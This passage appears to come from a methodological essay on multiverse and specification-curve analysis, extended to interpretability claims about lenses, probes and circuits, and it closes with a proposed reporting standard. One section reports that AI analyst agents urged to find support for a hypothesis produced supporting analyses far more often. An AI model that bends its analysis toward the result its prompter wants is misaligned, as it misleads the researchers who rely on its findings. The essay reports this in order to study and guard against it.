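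In the first study, the options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 as inconsistent because those combinations used one measure of cycle length to estimate the next period and another to exclude women, which left 120 data sets. The second study also asked women when they expected their next period, which added an option and brought its total to 210.

Durante and colleagues had reported p-values of 0.012 and 0.004 for religiosity. In the multiverse, only 7 of the 120 data sets from the first study gave a p-value below 0.05, compared with 88 of the 210 from the second. A grid with one cell per combination of choices shows which choices affected the p-values. For social attitudes, the result depended heavily on an ambiguous questionnaire answer that covered both casual dating and having one partner. The effect was nearly always significant when Steegen et al.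 counted the women who gave this answer as single, and never significant when they counted them as being in a relationship.

They propose to "deflate" the multiverse with better measurement or theory. A clearer questionnaire would have cut the 120 data sets to 40. Preregistration doesn't deflate the multiverse, because it commits researchers to one specification without showing what the others would have given. In *Silent Dissent*, for example, the Jacobian lens's lead in Gemma depended on the rank cutoff, even though the researchers had registered that cutoff in advance.

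### Plotting and testing the whole set

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added a standard plot and a significance test for the whole set of specifications. The set includes specifications that fit the theory, are expected to be statistically valid and aren't redundant. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are redundant, so an analyst has no reason to list both.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson tested a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Combining the options for five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and which regression to run, gave 1,728 specifications. The upper panel of a specification curve shows the estimates from lowest to highest, which here ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for hurricanes with feminine names. Marks in the lower panel show which options produced each estimate. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the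 predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

To test the curve as a whole, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They did this 500 times. In 425 of the shuffled data sets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so

p = 425 / 500 = 0.85

The real data therefore contained no more significant results than chance would usually produce.

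The test also shows why specifications are not independent samples. If they were, and names had no effect, agreement on the sign in 1,704 of 1,728 cases would be practically impossible. But the joint test for agreement on the sign gave a p-value of 0.156, because shuffled data often produced majorities about as large. All the specifications use the same storms, and most share most of their options. If a shuffle gives the deadliest storms feminine names, nearly every regression will link feminine names to more deaths. Adding specifications therefore doesn't add evidence the way adding storms would.

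The joint test also involves an analytic choice, since the analyst has to pick a statistic to summarize the curve. Simonsohn and colleagues also examined a field experiment that sent employers fictitious résumés. One finding was that applicants with distinctively Black names gained less from a better résumé. Testing this finding across 90 specifications gave a p-value of 0.030 using the median effect and 0.162 using the number of significant results. The main finding, that these applicants received fewer calls, was much more robust, with 85 of 90 specifications significant and a p-value below 0.002.

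Some methodologists doubt whether the joint test is useful. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, report concerns about what its p-value means and whether its null hypothesis is sensible. The developers of an R package for specification curves wrote on R-universe that they had long been uncertain when such a test is appropriate.

### Disputes over the list

A multiverse can hide a real effect if it includes poor specifications. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, showed this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raised depression by 0.20 standard deviations. Measuring inflammation with four imperfect blood markers made the observable effect somewhat smaller. They first listed options mechanically, combining 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers into 1,216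 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27 percent of the results were significant.

Half of those specifications controlled for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared effect distorts the relation between its causes. Many specifications also relied on a single unreliable marker. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could justify, which were two combinations of markers and three outlier rules. All six resulting specifications gave significant effects, with a median of 0.15.

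Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend combining options in one multiverse only when there is good reason to think them equivalent. Researchers should leave out options known to be worse, and run separate multiverses when they don't know which option is better or when the options answer different questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad's own example shows that careful selection may not be enough. If fatigue is a step through which inflammation causes depression, the analyst should control for it, and the six specifications based on this assumption showed no effect. The data couldn't show whether the assumption was right, and they knew only because they had created the data.

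Rohrer and colleagues accept these distinctions in theory but expect researchers to disagree about them in practice, or even to decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result. In one case they describe, two teams ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One team found only a small association with well-being, while the other found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

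Simonsohn and colleagues concede that the list of analyses reflects its author's judgment and say that no method could avoid this. They argue that publishing the list lets readers tell whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or just happened to report different ones. Selecting a whole family of analyses for its results without anyone noticing is also harder than selecting a single analysis that way.

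Readers can also mistake the spread of results for an estimate of the truth. Rohrer and colleagues repeat a warning about the "illusion of probability", in which the most frequent result seems the most likely to be correct, though it may be frequent only because many of the specifications are similar. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute over a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications, which seemed to show that findings in political science are not robust. A critic objected that many of the specifications violated the assumptions of their own regressions, and removing most of these made the results more stable. Linde and colleagues argue that readers should interpret estimates together with the choices behind them. A plot of the estimates alone hides those choices, and a specification curve becomes unreadable as the number of choices grows, so they propose a decision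 tree that keeps only the most influential choices.

### Specifications from AI analysts

AI agents can now produce the alternative analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave a data set, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate to agents built on four models from 2025, and let the agents make every other choice. An AI auditor approved 3,303 of the 4,946 runs across three data sets. Even the approved runs on US election survey data differed in the direction of the estimated effect.

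Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for analyses that supported it. The second group supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. Auditing reduced the gap but did not remove it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts along with the code and data.

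Agents make it easy to find choices that a human analyst might overlook. But the share of agents that reach a conclusion depends on their default tendencies and prompts, so it doesn't measure the share of defensible analyses that support that conclusion.

### A multiverse of circuits

Circuit discovery treats a model as a graph and searches for a small set of connections that explains a behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would reach the same conclusion. This matters because EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and a circuit could serve as evidence. Mahale used the smallest GPT-2, which has 32,491 connections in Mahale's version of the graph. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with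 the right name.

Mahale took every option from published software and registered the plan in advance:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that guides the search | 7 |
| Ablation, or what replaces the output of a removed connection | 7 |
| Type of altered prompt that supplies the replacement | 4, for five of the seven ablations |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
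| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

The five ablations that use altered prompts give 20 combinations, and the other two bring the total to 22. There are therefore 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

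A fixed piece of code turned each circuit into a statement about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. This gives nine possible conclusions. If n_c specifications support conclusion c and N is the total, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

modal share = max_c n_c / N

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different conclusions. If six of ten specifications point to early layers and four to late layers, the modal share is 60 percent and the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 percent. With k possible conclusions and many specifications, the flip rate can't go much above 1 − 1/k, which is 89 percent when k is 9.

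Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2 percent. The most common conclusion, reached by 41.1 percent of specifications, was a distributed circuit in early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in late layers at 28.5 percent. By location alone, 47.9 percent of specifications placed the circuit in early layers and 43.6 percent in late layers.

### What remains after fixing a choice

To measure how much one choice contributes, Mahale compared only specifications that share the same option. If g labels the groups with a shared option,

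flip rate within groups = 1 − Σ_g Σ_c n_gc(n_gc − 1) / Σ_g n_g(n_g − 1)

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with conclusions about layers only | 27.1% |

The choice of metric contributes more to the disagreement than any other choice, but it doesn't account for most of it. Comprehensiveness measures how much the behaviour degrades when the circuit is removed, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit performs alone. These two of the four metrics belong in separate multiverses by Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard, so 59.4 percent is a fairer figure than 73.2 percent for analysts who agree on the question.

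Mahale warns that standardizing the ablation would barely help, even though ablation strongly affects which circuit the search returns. But 78.8 percent of the variation in circuit size comes from the combination of ablation and altered prompt, and the table shows only the effect of fixing one of these at a time. Fixing both might reduce the flip rate much more, just as changing both the probe and the token position had a much larger effect in the medical study.

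Circuit size is a result of the other choices, so analysts can't agree on it in advance as they could on a metric. The near-even split between early and late layers comes largely from mixing very large circuits with smaller ones. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same conclusion, which Mahale's counts imply was "early, distributed". Of the remaining 4,869 circuits, 68 percent were in late layers and 19 percent in early ones.

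The largest circuits also lower the flip rate at fixed size, because they all lead to the same conclusion. Excluding them raises the rate from 27.5 to about 45 percent, based on Mahale's figures. Two analysts who find circuits of the same size, up to 2,000 connections, would therefore disagree almost half the time.

One possible defence is that different circuits may carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues. Mahale tested this by checking which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts, almost exactly what their overall accuracy would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015). The circuits therefore don't appear to be interchangeable. A typical pair also shared only 4 percent of its connections.

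### Unequal discards

The specifications that failed to produce a circuit were not spread evenly:

| Metric | Specifications discarded |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness accounts for a quarter of the planned specifications but 52 percent of those that remained. Uneven discards like these can change the flip rate even when the metrics still disagree as much as before. Suppose one metric always points to early layers and another always points to late layers, with 100 specifications each, so the flip rate is 50 percent. If 70 specifications with the second metric fail, the flip rate drops to 36 percent and the modal share rises from 50 to 77 percent.

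Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that researchers should report failed specifications, because complex computational methods often fail and published papers usually omit the failures. Mahale reports the discards for each metric but does not reweight the results, so the 73.2 percent figure covers only the specifications that survived, not all those planned.

### The comparison with random circuits

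Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes to check whether the discovered circuits were more consistent. Over all sizes, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than the random ones, 73.2 percent compared with 67.7 percent. At fixed size, the discovered circuits had a lower flip rate, 27.5 percent compared with 42.3 percent.

| Connections in circuit | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
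|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

About four fifths of the pairs in the overall figure compare circuits of different sizes. Mahale's counts imply that discovered circuits disagree in about 85 percent of those pairs and random circuits in about 74 percent. This gap outweighs the advantage discovered circuits have at fixed size.

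Comparing circuits of the same size is more informative, but the result depends on the size. Discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. A random circuit with 1,000 connections touches all 156 of the model's components, so every such circuit leads to the same conclusion, and this consistency is not evidence about the model. The results for small circuits are better evidence that circuit discovery finds real structure.

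### A standard for agreement

Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a conclusion as evidence only if enough specifications support it. With a tolerance of α, the rule is

modal share ≥ 1 − α

Tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent require modal shares of 95, 90 and 80 percent. The circuit conclusions meet none of these thresholds. Even the least detailed statement Mahale tested, with two possible conclusions, had a modal share of only 73 percent.

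A regulator wouldn't have to decide which specification is correct, which Mahale sees as an advantage, but someone would still have to decide which ones to count. A provider could raise the modal share by listing many variants of a favourable option. Vague conclusions also pass more easily than precise ones, and a high modal share doesn't rule out an error common to every specification. The rule is therefore more useful for rejecting fragile evidence than for certifying good evidence.

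The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026, so nobody knows whether larger models would give a higher or lower flip rate.

### What carries over to lenses and probes

No study appears to have run a full multiverse analysis on a lens or probing claim. Some papers vary two or three choices together, as Yang and Song did with their 24 settings for attention sinks, but none seems to test all combinations of readout, token position, score, threshold and aggregation method.

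Mahale's percentages can't be used to estimate flip rates for layerwise claims, because circuit discovery involves choosing among thousands of connections, while applying an onset rule involves choosing among a few dozen layers, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar. Some layerwise claims could have flip rates near zero. For example, the critical layers that Chen and colleagues found stayed the same across a range of thresholds.

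The flip rate suits claims with a few distinct outcomes, such as which of two signals appears first. It works less well for layer numbers. If an analyst divides a 30-layer model into thirds, onsets at layers 20 and 21 count as a disagreement, but onsets at layers 11 and 20 do not. The range of onset layers would be more informative.

Even for claims about order, the modal share depends on which thresholds the analyst lists. In the earlier invented example, signal A reached low thresholds first and signal B reached high ones first. A comes first in 80 percent of specifications with thresholds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but in 40 percent with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. Reporting the thresholds at which the order changes is clearer. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (Raitses, 2026) formalizes this approach as a map of which settings preserve an outcome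 and which change it, though its only demonstration is a small route-finding problem.

Mahale's problem with discards applies to layerwise work. A strict threshold can leave some prompts without an onset, as it did in Yang and Song's study. If the analyst drops those prompts, strict and lenient specifications describe different sets of prompts. Counting "no onset" as a possible conclusion avoids this. Layer bands can cause the same problem as circuit size when a rule selects them. In *Silent Dissent*, the Jacobian lens's lead in the larger Qwen model depended on the band, so a comparison that mixes bands could mislead.

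Computation is less of an obstacle for lenses than for many other methods. In computational social science, where each analysis can require a lot of computation, Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering a small set of the most important specifications. A lens researcher can store the activations once and reuse them to test hundreds of thresholds, cutoffs and averaging rules. Only a new trained lens or probe requires more fitting.

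The joint test also works for probes if the analyst refits them on shuffled labels under every specification. For a lens, which has no labels to shuffle, the analyst could score each prompt using a different prompt's answer. Like the permutation test for the best layer, both versions test only whether there is a signal, not where it appears or which signal comes first.

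## What a layerwise study should report

Readers can rarely rerun a layerwise analysis with different analytic choices, so the study has to report enough to show which conclusions depend on those choices. Several researchers have proposed general standards for interpretability, and much of what they recommend applies to lenses and probes.

### Existing proposals

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the usual way. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

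In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues show that similar false findings occur in neural networks with random weights. In one experiment, they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones at each layer of BERT and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. An analyst who compares the probes with guessing, which tests whether the information is there, would report that sentiment is readable from the first layer. One who compares them with random networks, which tests whether training put the information there, would report no onset.

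In a similar test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that the other layers lack this information, because word embeddings already contain much of it and it survives a pass through random layers. They found the same with geography. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38 percent by the end of the network, and trained layers did somewhat better than random ones. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they are explaining, test it against an explicit null such as a random network, and state the uncertainty and scope of the result.

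In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications and negative results and gradually agree on guidelines, including one to report thresholds. They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's results, then notice a problem that rerunning the original analysis could not have exposed, which is that the study scores components only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference instead, several components that had looked important have no effect or a negative one, and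 the auditors reject the central claim.

A study should also state which model and checkpoint it describes, because a layer number may not carry over to other models, or even to the same model trained from a different seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained from nine random seeds. The heads formed at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but at different depths. In the smallest model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

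### A standard for layerwise claims

None of these proposals covers the choices specific to layers, such as onset rules. A standard for layerwise studies could have nine items:

| What to report | Extra work |
|---|---|
| The claim in one sentence, and a result that would count against it | Some writing |
| Every analytic choice | A table in an appendix |
| The range of thresholds over which the claim holds | Recomputing onsets from stored curves |
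| A second readout | None to fit for the logit lens; otherwise fitting a lens or probes |
| A version of any rank result without a cutoff | Storing the ranks |
| The score at a layer chosen on held-out data | Splitting the data, and refitting any probes |
| A null | Repeating the analysis on shuffled or random data |
| Cases without a result, for each specification | Counting them |
| An intervention, if the claim is causal | A new experiment |

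The one-sentence claim should be specific enough for the data to refute. "At the last prompt token, the logit lens gives the English word a probability above 0.1 at an earlier layer than the Chinese word" would be false if the Chinese word passed 0.1 first, whereas "The model works in English" is hard to refute with any curve. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether researchers report findings clearly from whether the findings support the inferences drawn from them. If a paper gives the finding and the inference in separate sentences, a reader can accept one and reject the other.

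The list of choices should name the exact lens as well as its type. *Silent Dissent* reports that Gemma's readout for the abandoned premise was 0.24 with a Jacobian lens the researchers fitted themselves, but 0.105 with a published lens fitted to Gemma's base model. Both values are reliably above zero, so the main finding holds, but a reader who knew only that the study used "a Jacobian lens" could not explain a replication that found half the effect.

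Reporting onsets at several thresholds is more informative than reporting only their average. Trott, whose onsets are points in training rather than layers, averages each one over many thresholds to avoid depending on any single value, but an average can hide a change of order. In the earlier example with signals A and B, averaging the onsets at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 puts both signals at layer 4.67, even though A comes first at the two lower thresholds and B comes first at 0.5.

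A second readout is most useful if its bias is opposite to that of the first. The logit lens tends to show predictions late and the tuned lens tends to show them early, so if one signal comes first under both, neither bias is likely to explain the order. The two readouts need not agree on details. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, the scores that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens gave individual tokens had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.60, so the strongest tokens differed between the two lenses. The study should also show both curves, because a flat second curve neither supports nor contradicts the first.

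Reporting a version without a cutoff shows whether a result depends on the cutoff, as the Jacobian lens's lead in *Silent Dissent* did in some models. Testing on held-out data helps avoid reporting a layer's score that is high only by chance.

The right null depends on the claim. Shuffled labels suit a claim that information is present, and random weights suit a claim that the model learned it. A comparison between two words needs a case where the first word is wrong. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which studies components that let language models take images as input, uses lenses in one test to compare the words *dog* and *cat* on parts of an image. Under the logit lens, *dog* scored higher than *cat* until about layer 45 on pictures of cats with no dogs in them. An analyst who had looked only at pictures of dogs could have concluded that the model recognizes them much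 earlier than it does. The paper corrects for this by taking how often *dog* scores higher on dogs and subtracting how often it scores higher on cats. In a study of English and Chinese, the analyst could compare the English and Chinese words for *book* on prompts about flowers. If English leads there too, the lens favours English words whatever the prompt is about.

Reporting how many tokens have no onset layer shows how many the average onset layer leaves out. In Balogh's data on GPT-2, the tuned lens did not rank the correct next token first at any layer for 53 percent of tokens, so an average onset layer would describe fewer than half of them. At the output, 39 percent were correct, so about 8 percent were correct at some layer but wrong at the end. Whether these tokens have an onset depends on how the study defines onset.

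The last item applies when a paper claims, for example, that a model "uses" a representation or "decides" at a layer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that such papers should also list the assumptions that connect the intervention to the causal claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For example, an analyst who deletes a property from a layer assumes that the deletion removes all of it. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a further audit of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear.

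### A worked example with 144 specifications

Suppose a study claims that when a model translates, English becomes readable before the target language. The analyst tries every combination of these options:

- Three readouts: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens.
- Two token sets for each language, with and without synonyms.
- Four onset rules: a probability threshold, a persistence rule, a fraction of the peak and a rank cutoff. Each has a lenient, a medium and a strict setting.
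- Two ways of averaging: over the curves before finding the onset, or over the onsets of individual prompts.

This gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 specifications. In this invented case, English comes earlier in 100 of them, the two languages tie in 30, and English comes later in 14. Then

modal share = 100 / 144 = 0.69

flip rate = 1 − (100 × 99 + 30 × 29 + 14 × 13) / (144 × 143) = 0.47

Two analysts who picked specifications at random would disagree almost half the time. The modal share is also below the 80 percent that Mahale's most lenient standard requires.

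The definition of a tie affects both numbers. If onsets one layer apart also count as ties, some of the 100 will probably become ties. Mahale checked a similar choice by moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits, and the flip rate stayed between 0.70 and 0.77. A layerwise study can vary its definition of a tie in the same way.

To find the choice responsible, the analyst sorts the results by each choice in turn. Sorting by readout gives:

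| Readout | English earlier | Tie | English later | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jacobian lens | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Tuned lens | 12 | 22 | 14 | 0.66 |

Among pairs of specifications that share a readout, the flip rate falls to 0.31. If the rate is 0.45 among pairs that share a token set, and 0.47 among pairs that share an onset rule, an onset setting or an averaging method, then the readout is the most influential single choice.

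The analyst should next check whether a particular combination of choices produces the contrary results. For example, the tuned lens might put English earlier in 12 specifications and tie in 12 without synonyms, but tie in 10 and put English later in 14 with synonyms. All the contrary results would then come from one combination of lens and token set, and fixing both choices would lower the flip rate to 0.27. Dividing the results into smaller groups does not by itself lower the rate, because the formula never compares a specification with itself.

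The modal share of 0.69 depends partly on how many readouts of each kind the analyst included. Leaving out the tuned lens would raise it to 0.92, and adding a second tuned lens with the same results would lower it to 0.58.

The paper should report each readout separately. The readouts measure different things, and the tuned lens's training tends to hide English, so disagreement between readouts is not necessarily evidence against the claim. For example, the paper might report that the output layer decodes English first under every specification, that the Jacobian lens mostly agrees, and that the tuned lens gives no consistent order.

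Suppose the rows of the table were the lenient, medium and strict settings instead of the three lenses. The overall flip rate would still be 0.47, and fixing the setting would still lower it to 0.31. But the strict results would now count against the claim, because all three settings measure when a language becomes readable and the claim includes no threshold for readability. The analyst could narrow the claim to English reaching low scores first, or withdraw it.

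*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) makes a related distinction for statistical models in social science: some specifications give different results because they rest on different causal assumptions, and others because they model the same assumptions differently. The paper recommends including only causal assumptions that someone is prepared to defend, and reporting how much of the disagreement comes from them. It applies this approach to three well-known multiverses whose results had seemed fragile. One result still looked fragile, another had varied mainly because of specifications that no defended assumption allowed, and the verdict on the third reversed. The paper also warns that the spread of results can't show which causal assumptions are right. In a layerwise study, counting specifications likewise can't show which lens to trust.

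### Registering the analysis in advance

Researchers can commit to a list of specifications before they see any results. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes how preregistration reached machine learning. At a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, reviewers judged experimental plans before results existed. In the paper's own, lighter method, the researcher saves each plan as a text file in a public repository that records the date.

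*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment takes seconds to repeat, because researchers can try configurations until one works, and readers never see the others. Some researchers doubt that preregistration is worthwhile in such cases, but the argument for it is even stronger for lenses, since trying another threshold on stored activations takes almost no time.

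A useful registration also fixes how the researchers will describe each outcome. Before the main experiment on circuits, Mahale drafted one abstract for each possible direction of the result. Mahale also logged every later change to the plan, with the date and whether the affected result had already been seen. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated explanations of neurons, worded three possible outcomes before extending its pilot, and it discloses a registered follow-up that was never run.

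*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how rules appear and disappear during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The last category matters in layerwise work because a signal may never reach the threshold for onset. An analyst who has not planned for this can later decide whether to count the missing onset as a failure, count it as a late onset or drop the prompt.

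A single threshold is still arbitrary when it is preregistered. Registering the whole list of specifications, along with the wording for each outcome, deals with this problem. Analysts who have already looked at the curves can still register a test on new prompts or another model. Preregistration does not solve the file-drawer problem, in which researchers leave unsuccessful studies unpublished.

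### Objections to the standard

For lenses, the most obvious objection, that this takes too much computation, is mostly unfounded. The 144 specifications require only six sets of curves, one for each combination of readout and token set, and each set gives 24 results through simple arithmetic. Probes take more computation, since a null with 20 shuffles at 32 layers means fitting 640 extra probes for each type of probe. Méloux and colleagues point out that 20 repetitions are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21, and that shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the model. Interventions take the most computation, but a paper that makes no causal claim doesn't need them.

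Passing all nine items could also give false assurance. The specifications in the example share the same model, prompts and token position. If many of the prompts contain the English answer, English could come first in all 144 specifications, and adding a hundred more using the same prompts would not reveal the problem. The logit lens and the tuned lens also share the model's unembedding and any bias in it. Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and Lin and Liu worry that authors will copy standard paragraphs about assumptions without thinking about them. A well-chosen null can catch some shared flaws, but a study that meets the standard has still shown only that its claim holds under the variations tested.

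A strict standard could discourage exploratory work. Nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens started this line of research, yet it would have failed most of the nine items. Méloux and colleagues exempt work that generates hypotheses from their recommendations. But a later paper may cite an exploratory layer number as an established fact. It would be better to apply the standard to claims than to papers. An exploratory study could then freely publish its curves and suggest an interpretation, and anyone relying on a layer number or an order of events would have to test it first.

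Interventions change the model instead of just reading it, but they also involve analytic choices, so studies that use them still need this reporting. Mahale's circuits came from interventions, and the conclusions drawn from them still had a flip rate of 73 percent. Méloux and colleagues give a simple example of how one kind of intervention can mislead. Suppose components A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still has the right value, and the same is true of setting B to 0. An analyst who sets only one component to 0 at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the model uses A.

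The same could happen if a model carries an answer at two token positions and an analyst deletes it from only one. Claims about what a model uses still require interventions, because readouts alone can't establish them. As with readouts, a study should name the choices behind its interventions and test at least one alternative.

### A short version for small studies

A student project or blog post may cover one model and a few dozen prompts. It can meet a shorter standard using only the activations it already has:

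1. State the claim in one sentence that names the model, readout, token position and threshold.
2. Plot the score at every layer, with some individual prompts as well as the average.
3. Repeat the analysis at half and double the threshold, and with one other readout. Combined with the original settings, this gives six specifications, few enough to print in full.
4. Score each prompt with another prompt's answer as a null. For a probe, shuffle the labels.
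5. Give the number of prompts that never reached the threshold.
6. Write "readable at layer 20" rather than "decided at layer 20", unless an intervention supports the stronger claim.
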